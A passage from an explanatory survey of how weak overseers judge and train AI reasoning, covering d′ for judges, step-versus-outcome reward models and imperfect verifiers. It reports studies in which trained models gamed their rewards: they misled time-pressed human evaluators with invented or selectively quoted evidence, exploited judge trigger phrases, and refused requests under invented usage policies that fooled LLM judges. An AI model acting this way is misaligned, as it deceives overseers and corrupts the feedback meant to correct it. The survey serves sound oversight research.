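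d′ = z(share of flawed solutions rejected) − z(share of correct solutions rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who guesses rejects flawed and correct solutions equally often, so their d′ is 0.

Suppose an overseer judges 100 flawed and 100 correct solutions:

| Overseer | Flawed rejected | Correct rejected | Verdicts right | d′ |
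|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 50 | 16 | 67% | 1 |
| Merely stricter | 84 | 50 | 67% | 1 |
| Better at discriminating | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2 |

A test containing only flawed solutions couldn't distinguish the last two overseers. Even overall accuracy can mislead if most solutions are flawed. If 80% were flawed, becoming stricter would raise an overseer's accuracy from about 57% to 77% without making it any better at telling which solutions were flawed.

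By this standard, the critic in the successful Qwen pairing helped the judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The judge rejected about 39% of incorrect answers without the critic and 67% with it, while rejecting about 5% of correct answers in both cases.

A proposer's defense can make a judge better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones but also much more lenient. Given only the answers to the logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 rejected about 60% of incorrect answers and 35% of correct ones. When it also read Opus 4.6's defense, it rejected 30% of incorrect answers and 4% of correct ones, and its discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.6 to 1.2. When a critic also took part, it rejected 53% of incorrect answers and about 1% of correct ones.

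### Tone and missing steps

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice flaws in a model's explanation. Each of 800 participants read one explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, and was then asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some explanations were unaltered, and others had a deliberately added flaw.

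Participants reported an error in 69% of explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 16% of the unaltered explanations. Readers can point to a contradiction in the text, but they may think a missing step is too obvious to need stating.

People who noticed a flaw rated their trust in the system at 2.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.1 for people who missed one. Those who missed it gave about the same ratings as people who had read an unaltered explanation. People who already disagreed with the judgment may have read more critically, so the experiment can't show that noticing the flaw lowered trust.

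Confident wording also made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 50% of explanations with hedged language such as "might", 47% of those with neutral language and 41% of those with confident language such as "definitely". Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny.

The tone figures don't show how much of this is a change in people's ability to tell flawed explanations from unaltered ones, because the figures appear to combine the two. They average 46%, close to the average for all four kinds of explanation (48%) and well below the average for flawed ones (58%). Part of the effect may be that confident wording made people less willing to report any error.

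The researchers' tests on models separate the two effects better. They tried three prompts for finding missing steps:

| Prompt | Missing steps noticed | Unaltered explanations wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| List of possible error types | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Specific request to find missing steps | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

The d′ values are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates in the other two columns. Listing the kinds of error made the model much better at telling whether a step was missing. The specific request found even more missing steps, but only because it made the model far more likely to report one, even when nothing was missing. An overseer who compared only hit rates would choose the specific request, which is the wrong prompt if false alarms do serious harm.

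### When a longer account makes judges stricter

A proposer's defense made the judge more lenient with Opus 4.5, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) found that a detailed account of how a model reached and checked its answer made the judge less lenient. The judge in that study could see all the evidence.

Five models judged restaurant recommendations that had to satisfy several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Each recommendation was either correct or violated one requirement, and a customer review always revealed the violation. The researchers varied only the account accompanying each recommendation. The most elaborate account included a claim to have checked the requirement that a wrong recommendation violated.

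| Account | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Verdicts right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 |

The judges still noticed errors when the accounts were longer, but the longer accounts made them reject many more correct recommendations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the judges' threshold for rejecting a recommendation and didn't change how well they could tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

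The evidence that discrimination stayed the same is weak, because the judges caught almost every error from the start. The share of errors they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, a difference of about four judgments out of 285. If it had stayed at 1.4%, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. The evidence that wrongful rejections increased is much stronger. The experiment also doesn't show whether a false account can hide an error that the judge would have to search for.

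The effect varied greatly between models. Going from no account to the most elaborate one raised wrongful rejections from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next-80B, but only from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen's confidence scores were no help in identifying its errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

The judges wrongly rejected recommendations partly because they couldn't tell which restaurant each review described. They gave this as the reason for about 60% of their wrongful rejections. With the most elaborate account, adding the restaurant's name to each review cut Qwen's rate of wrongful rejections from 96% to 65%. Even with the names, Qwen and the other two open models rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the judges counted a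 requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it.

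## Step labels as a training signal

Locating the first error takes an overseer longer than giving a verdict, and experts agree less about the result. The extra effort is worthwhile only if a model learns more from step labels than from a single label for the whole solution.

### What a learner gets from each label

An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct. To train one on Solution A, a developer labels the solution "incorrect" and uses that label as the target after every step, including steps 1 and 2, which contain no mistake. A process reward model gets a separate target for each step:

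| | Outcome label | Step labels, up to the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Solution A (wrong overlap in step 3) | Incorrect | Correct, correct, incorrect |
| Solution B (no errors) | Correct | Correct for all five steps |
| Solution D (two errors that cancel) | Correct | Incorrect at step 1 |

The step labels add nothing to the outcome label for Solution B, but for Solution A they narrow the possible locations of the error from five to one. For Solution D, the step labels and the outcome label conflict only if the outcome label comes from checking the final answer.

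A learner can sometimes infer where a mistake is from outcome labels alone. If solutions A and B share their first two steps but only B is right, the mistake in A probably comes later. This requires similar solutions with different outcomes, which are rare on hard problems. Lightman and colleagues point out that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that one more is incorrect adds little.

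### How step labels become scores

After each step t, a process reward model outputs a probability rₜ that the solution is correct so far. If the first error is in step j, training adjusts the model to increase

log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log rⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − rⱼ)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right location. If the model outputs 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 for the first three steps of Solution A, whose first error is in step 3, that probability is 0.95 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.20), or about 68%. Lightman and colleagues trained only on steps up to the first error, while Uesato and colleagues also trained their model to mark every later step incorrect.

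Best-of-N selection needs one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are. Another option is to take the lowest step score, which can rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has 20 steps that each score 0.98, and another has four steps that score 0.98 and one that scores 0.75. Multiplying ranks the short solution higher, at 0.69 to 0.67, despite its doubtful step, while taking the minimum ranks the long one higher. The choice hardly mattered in practice, as Lightman and colleagues selected a correct answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

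Researchers can also combine the scores with voting by adding the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. If three solutions reach 37 and score 0.4 each, while one reaches 33 and scores 0.9, then 37 wins the weighted vote by 1.2 to 0.9, but choosing the highest-scoring solution gives 33. Uesato and colleagues found weighted voting slightly better, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit.

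Developers can also use the scores directly in training. In one of Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the model proposed 96 versions of the next step, the process reward model picked the best, and the model continued from there. The researchers then trained the model on the finished solutions. A developer who instead uses each step's score as a reward has to be careful about length, because ten steps that score 0.9 add up to a larger total reward than five perfect ones.

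### Similar answers, different reasoning

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to compare the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step. One such solution reached the correct number of face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

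| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating people's solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
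| Rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The researchers concluded that outcome supervision is enough for accurate answers, but that sound reasoning requires process supervision or a reward model that imitates it. Much of the evidence for this comes from models that imitated solutions written by people. The researchers count this as process supervision, but it differs from learning from an overseer's step labels.

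The fairest test of step labels compares the two reward models that chose among solutions from the same imitation-trained model. The process reward model did slightly better than the outcome reward model on both measures. However, the researchers checked the reasoning in only 200 solutions per model, and the error rates depended heavily on whether one annotator or both had to report a mistake. The process reward model's rate ranged from 0.5% to 6.5%, so the experiment isn't enough evidence that it selected better reasoning. The process reward model also had few labels to learn from, covering 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions.

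The outcome reward model's predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the final answer. Timing may also matter, because before a model has made its mistake, the outcome label depends on something it hasn't written yet. Even a perfect reader would often predict "correct" for a solution that later fails. The researchers warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

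A process reward model can also help a system decide when not to answer. When one system declined to answer the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, the share of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### A larger test on harder problems

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues tried again with far more labels, a version of GPT-4, and competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their own dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labelers knew the correct final answer but didn't see a worked solution. They marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one.

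The researchers mostly gave labelers solutions that had wrong final answers but that the current process reward model rated highly, because the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. As a result, only about 14% of the labeled solutions reached the right answer, although 73% of the labeled steps were correct. In a smaller simulation, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling solutions at random.

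Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, the finished process reward model chose a correct answer 78.2% of the time. It clearly beat the outcome reward model, which did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

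The process reward model still missed errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The reward model accepted a step that counted five ways for this to happen. There are ten, because for each of the five colors Alice could move, Bob could return either of two balls of that color.

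This experiment alone doesn't show that step labels caused the improvement, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many, chosen at random, while the process reward model had a smaller set chosen to expose its mistakes. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with much smaller models. Their large process reward model played the overseer, and they trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels:

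- step labels from the large reward model, up to the first error;
- one label per solution from the large reward model, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

Step labels worked best at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large reward model worked better than those from checking the answer.

The choice of outcome baseline changes what the experiment measures. A program that checks final answers accepts Solution D, so step labels can beat it partly by giving better verdicts. When the large reward model supplies both kinds of label, both imply the same verdict on every solution, and the remaining advantage comes from showing where the error is. Lightman and colleagues consider this comparison more relevant because they think the MATH dataset exaggerates the problem of right answers with wrong reasoning. This comparison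 is also the better guide for proofs, where an overseer has to read the work in either case. For a developer with an answer key, the realistic alternative to step labels is still the automated final-answer check.

The simulated overseer was probably more consistent than people would be. It always applied the same threshold, while human experts often disagree about where a proof first goes wrong. Inconsistent error locations might be less useful as training data.

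These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that both kinds of supervision gave similar answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. In their data, a few step labels were about as useful as many outcome labels, and the 2022 experiment used roughly this combination. Step labels were more useful when both sets were large.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labelers with a procedure that needs only an answer key:

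1. A model called the completer reads the solution up to the end of a step and finishes it several times. The main experiments used eight continuations.
2. A program checks the final answer of each continuation.
3. The step gets a hard label of 1 if any continuation is right and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, it gets a soft label equal to the share that are right.

After step 2 of Solution A, six of eight continuations might reach 33, giving a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.75. After step 3, most would subtract the wrong overlap and answer 37. But if one used the fact that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 to correct the mistake and reach 33, step 3 would get a hard label of 1 even though it is wrong.

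More continuations make the hard label more likely to mark a wrong step as correct. If a continuation recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the label will be wrong 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. The opposite error happens on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step, all eight continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the step will get a label of 0.

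These labels therefore measure how likely the completer is to succeed from a step, not whether the step is correct. The completer can often succeed after a harmless slip and often fail after a valid step that begins a difficult argument. Using a stronger completer could also change the label of the same step.

On easy problems, success and correctness usually coincide. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps of grade-school solutions by hand, and hard labels from four continuations matched 86% of them. Accuracy fell with more continuations, as the calculation above would suggest. They used the labels to train reward models, which then chose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B:

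| Selection method | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 88.2% | 45.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 92.6% | 45.3% |
| Process reward model | 93.3% | 47.0% |
| Process reward model with weighted voting | 92.5% | 48.1% |

The process reward model also gave better rewards for training. Reinforcement learning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 31.3% with an outcome reward model, and to 33.0% with the process reward model giving rewards after each step. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the outcome reward model and to 84.1% with the process reward model.

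On competition problems, a reward model trained on the automatic labels outperformed one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. This doesn't show that the automatic labels are more accurate, because Wang and colleagues had four times as much data, and it came from models like the ones they tested, while the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4.

The reward models did worse when they judged stronger models, so a process reward model can become a weak overseer as the model it trains improves. When a small reward model chose among a large model's solutions, it was less accurate than a majority vote, which picks the most common answer. Mistral-7B's reward model initially beat the majority vote on competition problems by 2.2 points, but fell 1.2 points behind it after reinforcement learning had improved Mistral-7B.

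Using the chance of success itself as a reward can also score a failed attempt above a successful one. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem. On one attempt, its chance is 90% after each of the first two steps, then falls to 0 when it makes a mistake in the third. On another attempt, its chance is 30% after the first step, 40% after the second and 100% after the third. The rewards add up to 1.8 for the failed attempt and 1.7 for the successful one.

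Rewarding the change in the chance at each step fixes this. The failed attempt earns 0.4 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.5 and the successful one earns −0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5. The changes always add up to the final outcome minus the starting chance. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that rewarding these changes, known as advantages, leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome. It also constructs a case in which rewarding the chances themselves leads to a worse policy.

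### How much harder is learning from outcomes?

In the experiments, models usually learned more per solution from step labels than from outcome labels. Theorists have asked whether outcome labels are inherently less informative or researchers just haven't made the best use of them.

Jia and colleagues consider a learner with n solutions of H steps each and one total score per solution. They assume that the total is the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner finds step rewards whose sums match the totals, then trains on them as if an overseer had supplied them. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated performance of a new policy is at most a constant times

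H^(3/2) · √(C · log(K/δ)/n)

Here K is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step in a given state and how often the policy that produced the data took it.

C concerns single steps, whereas researchers had generally assumed that learning from outcomes would require coverage of whole solutions. Coverage of whole solutions can be exponentially harder to achieve. For example, if a new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 particular steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole solution. The theorem implies that, with good coverage of single steps, outcome supervision needs at most some power of H times as much data as process supervision.

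If many solutions reach the same state by different routes and continue from it in different ways, errors in the learned rewards before that state can't cancel the errors after it in every solution. They could cancel in a single solution if one step is rated too high and the next too low.

This argument works only if solutions share states, which is a problem for language models. If a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the state is all the text so far, two different solutions can never end in the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps is then essentially the same as coverage of whole solutions. The theorem would be more useful if differently worded solutions counted as being in the same state, for example when both have established that there are 25 multiples of 4.

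Ren and Xie (2026) give a more precise answer in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* When step rewards sum to the total reward and the data has good coverage, a learner with outcome labels needs on the order of H⁴/ε² solutions to get within ε of the best policy, where H is the number of steps per solution. The known minimum with step rewards is on the order of H³/ε². By this comparison, and ignoring constants, learning from outcome labels takes about H times as many solutions, or 20 times as many for 20-step solutions.

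However, a proof is valid only if every step is valid, so its validity doesn't add up step by step. For this kind of objective, Ren and Xie prove that a learner with only outcome labels may need a number of solutions that grows as 2^H, even with good coverage of individual steps.

Suppose a light comes on only when 20 switches are all set correctly. If the settings are random, the light comes on about once in a million attempts, and you learn almost nothing about any particular switch from a failure. If an overseer marks every switch right or wrong, one attempt is enough to learn the correct settings.

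First-error labels are much more useful if the overseer keeps labeling new solutions as the model improves. If the overseer marks only the first wrong switch in a fixed set of random attempts, the learner rarely finds out anything about the last switches, because an early one is usually wrong. But a learner who can correct the marked switch and try again needs at most 20 labels.

This is a worst case. Outcome labels are informative if, for example, a model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, independently, because 36% of its solutions are then correct throughout. Ren and Xie also identify conditions under which the outcome preserves enough information about the steps for efficient learning.

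Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers how much an outcome reveals about an early step. Later steps may repair an early mistake, or they may ruin the solution even if the early step was right. Either way, the outcome depends less on that step. If at most a fraction η of the signal survives each later step, n outcomes can be used to evaluate a step only if it is within about

ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η)

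steps of the end, where Δ² measures how strongly the step affects the state immediately after it. With a million outcomes, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the limit is about 110 steps. With η = 0.7, it is about 32. Collecting more outcomes helps slowly: when η = 0.9, doubling the data extends the limit by fewer than seven steps.

Emadi argues that this setting falls outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because coverage gets exponentially worse as solutions get longer. As a compromise, an overseer could check the solution at intervals. If the signal fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checks are best. The overseer wouldn't have to label every step, but would still have to judge whether the solution was sound up to each check.

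These analyses compare how many solutions a learner needs, assuming that labels are accurate or that errors average out. They don't cover the cost of labels or systematic overseer error. If a program can check the answers, 20 times as many outcome labels may cost less than one set of expert step labels. If an expert has to read a whole proof to give a verdict, naming the first wrong step may add little to the cost. If overseers consistently accept a certain kind of gap, more labels will only teach the model more reliably that the gap is acceptable.

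### Process reward models with few or no step labels

Recent methods try to get step scores without step labels. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use only the correctness of the final answer. They object that scoring a step by sampling continuations measures later success, and that averaging step scores holds every step equally responsible for a failure. Their method, LCA, instead assumes that a solution is wrong if and only if it contains a wrong step.

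Their model estimates the probability pₜ that the solution contains an error by the end of step t. To predict whether the whole solution is wrong, it averages these probabilities, weighting each pₜ in proportion to e^(pₜ/α). A small α gives most of the weight to the highest probabilities. For Solution A, good estimates might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.58, which understates how likely the solution is to be wrong, but with α = 0.1 the weighted average is 0.90.

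When the researchers used the highest probability alone, the model gave meaningful estimates only after the last step, so it became an ordinary outcome reward model. LCA was better than earlier methods trained on outcomes at both locating errors and choosing among solutions.

The researchers prove that their method can learn the right step labels if correct beginnings don't appear overwhelmingly in failed solutions. This condition can fail on a problem that the model almost never solves, because even a correct beginning nearly always leads to a wrong answer. The method also shares the weakness of checking final answers, since it would label every step of Solution D correct.

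Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also use no answer keys in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They insert marks for "correct" and "incorrect" after the steps of a solution and measure the probability an ordinary language model assigns to those marks. This gives a score to every possible location of the first error. They score several solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones, and train a process reward model to choose the locations with the best joint score.

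This improved accuracy at locating errors on ProcessBench by up to 15 percentage points over the same language model scoring each solution separately. When the process reward model chose among 256 solutions by a small Llama model, it beat picking the most common answer by up to 6.9 points. When choosing among eight, it was competitive with process reward models trained on human labels. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, versus 4.25 hours for a version trained on labels.

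The gains of 15 and 6.9 points are best cases. The method also gets all its judgments from the original language model. Training can make a model use its knowledge better, but without an overseer who knows something the model doesn't, the method has no independent way to correct an error that the model consistently overlooks.

### Do large reasoning models learn from step rewards?

According to Gadetsky and colleagues, the most popular reinforcement learning methods for reasoning still give one outcome reward to the whole response. Leading companies don't publish all the details of their training, so some may also use step rewards.

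One obstacle is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes instead of reasoning better. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a process reward model trained on correct labels was quickly hacked. Their unsupervised process reward model was still hacked, but less often and less severely. A small Qwen model trained with it was 4% more accurate than one trained on outcome rewards.

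Rewarding a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative to readers. Grading with an answer key puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, but it accepts solutions like D. Developers can't grade proofs in ordinary prose this way.

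## Training on comparisons, verdicts and critiques

Without an answer key, the reward has to come from an overseer's judgment of the work. Most of the accuracy figures so far are for overseers judging solutions by models that hadn't trained against those overseers. Training makes a model write more of whatever its overseer accepts, and this change in the solutions can change the overseer's accuracy.

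### Why a good test score isn't enough

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, half of them correct. An overseer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, except that it accepts all five wrong solutions that open with a certain phrase. This exception lowers the overseer's accuracy from 85% to 84.6%, a drop that would be hard to notice in an ordinary test. But if each accepted solution earns a reward of 1, wrong solutions with the phrase earn 1 on average, while correct solutions earn 0.9. Training can therefore favor the phrase over correctness, until the model uses the phrase in every solution and the overseer accepts all the wrong ones.

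In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on competition mathematics, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30%.

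Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. The review describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a model reached 85.6% on arithmetic tasks with correct rewards, but only 0.6% when the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it, because the advantage was too small.

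For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes an overseer's quality as

J = share of correct solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

An overseer who accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. If J is above zero, the overseer's errors mainly slow the model's improvement. If J is zero or below, more training doesn't help and may make the model worse. But J describes only the solutions the model is writing now. In the example with the phrase, J is about 0.69 at the start and can't be above zero by the end.

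Ordinary judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a case where training against a language model judge turned 94% of outputs into "Thought Process:", an opening the judge tended to approve. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### Fooling people and other judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could have a similar effect on people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, so they were weak overseers mainly because they had little time.

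For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too little human data to do the same for programming. Their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
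|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval by evaluators | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in false positives | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. The researchers measured false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two possible answers were right less than half the time.

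The reading model had learned to invent or selectively quote evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass all of an evaluator's own tests while being wrong. These models are old and small, so the numbers may not apply today. The programming result also comes from imitating a weak overseer's tests, not from training on human preferences. Even so, it directly shows that training can move errors to places an overseer doesn't check.

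A more capable judge might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general chatbot tasks. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120B, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to predict them. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. After training, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model on a fixed test.

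Models trained on immediate scores earned higher and higher scores from the small judge, but their scores from the large model eventually fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges also earned very high scores from the large model, which would normally suggest that they had improved.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This fooled the large model, even though its instructions prohibited such manipulation. The tactic also worked on a popular chatbot test judged by GPT-4.1, where a small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time.

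Developers often use a second judge to check whether a model is exploiting the first. This experiment shows that the check can fail when both judges have the same weakness. The small judges may have picked up this weakness from the large model, since they were trained on its written reasoning, but GPT-4.1 was not used to train them.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, a study of judges for agents that operate phones and computers, argue that developers should usually accept somewhat more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. They consider a model that produces a good solution with probability p. An overseer accepts good solutions with probability ρ and bad ones with probability α, so the average reward is

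pρ + (1 − p)α = α + (ρ − α)p

Training pushes p upward more strongly when ρ − α, which equals J, is larger. Fewer false positives also mean that a larger share of the rewarded solutions are good.

But lowering α by 10 points changes ρ − α as much as raising ρ by 10 points, so the formula doesn't show that false positives are worse. Making the overseer stricter can weaken the signal even when it raises the share of rewarded solutions that are good. Suppose half of the solutions are good, and the overseer goes from accepting 90% of good ones and 10% of bad ones to accepting 70% and 5%. The share of rewarded solutions that are good rises from 90% to 93%, but ρ − α falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

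The difficulty of the problem affects whether it is worse to accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one. Many training methods sample a group of solutions to each problem and reward each solution relative to the group's average. On a hard problem, if all eight solutions in a group are wrong and the overseer accepts one, training makes that wrong solution more likely. If one is correct and the overseer rejects all eight, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. On very easy problems, rejecting a correct solution does more harm. If all eight solutions are correct and the overseer rejects one, training makes that correct solution less likely. If only one is wrong and the overseer accepts all eight, the rewards are again equal and the model learns nothing.

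Weak overseers are most needed on hard problems, so false positives are a greater worry there than false negatives. The difference is larger if the errors are systematic, because a model can exploit false positives only by writing wrong solutions, whereas it can avoid false negatives by writing its correct solutions in a form the overseer accepts, such as standard notation, which may do little harm.

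Experiments with random errors give only modest support for treating false positives as worse than false negatives. *Rate or Fate?* found that, for the same J, many false positives were often more damaging than many false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on code in which a model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives.

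*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also tested combinations of false positive and false negative rates on code. In ten pairs of settings, the two rates were swapped. The model did better with more false negatives in six pairs, better with more false positives in three, and equally well in one. Most settings had only one run, and each score is the run's peak, so it would miss a later collapse. The paper doesn't claim that either kind of error is generally preferable.

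False negatives matter more when an overseer makes hardly any false positives. Programs that compare final answers usually make few false positives, but they can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of rejected answers were correct. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model to catch such mistakes. In one comparison in the review, correcting false negatives raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

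False negatives also become a problem when correct solutions are rare. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts include a correct one 34% of the time. If the overseer rejects half of all correct solutions, the chance of rewarding a correct one falls to 18%, so the model gets useful feedback on that problem about half as often.

### Learning to compare

Singh and colleagues, who designed the tournament method V1-Infer, also developed V1-PairRL, which trains one model to write programs and to compare them. In each round, the model writes four solutions to a problem and earns a reward of 1 for each that passes all the tests. It then reads solutions in pairs and gives each a score, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The target is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

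If a score is within 0.2 of its target, the model earns 1 minus the distance between them, and otherwise it earns nothing for that score. The reward for the comparison is the average over the two solutions. For example, scoring a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 earns 0.9, while scoring both 0.5 earns nothing.

Without the 0.2 limit, a model could score every solution 0.5 and always receive a reward of 0.5, without distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones.

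The same model writes and judges the solutions, which creates another danger. If it were rewarded for judging two wrong solutions, it might start writing empty programs, because they are easy to recognize as wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore use only pairs with at least one correct solution.

A small Qwen model trained this way, with V1-PairRL, had a higher success rate on the first attempt than one that spent all eight attempts per problem on writing solutions. The gain was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points on three sets of programming problems. V1-PairRL also did better than a version trained to judge solutions one at a time. With 16 solutions to choose from, it picked a correct one 53.9% of the time on one set, compared with 47.4% for that version.

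Training on comparisons of the model's current solutions worked better than training on comparisons of solutions collected beforehand. This fits the idea that a judge has to keep up with the model it judges. The experiment shows that learning to compare is useful practice for a model, but because the tests supplied the correct answer for every reward, it doesn't show that a weak overseer's comparisons can replace them.

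Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics using a weaker judge's comparisons as the reward. The model learned to exploit the comparisons faster than verdicts on single solutions, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Direct comparison may therefore be a worse reward than such verdicts, even when it helps an overseer choose among existing solutions.

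### Verdicts that need valid reasons

For proofs, Shao and colleagues trained a verifier whose verdicts then served as rewards for a proof writer. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had experts score a sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earned

1 − |s′ − s|

The researchers added the meta-verification described earlier to discourage the verifier from inventing flaws. Experts scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

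The proof writer had a related problem. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment. To earn the second part in full, the model had to give its proof the same score as the verifier and support that score with a valid analysis. The possible rewards include:

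| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
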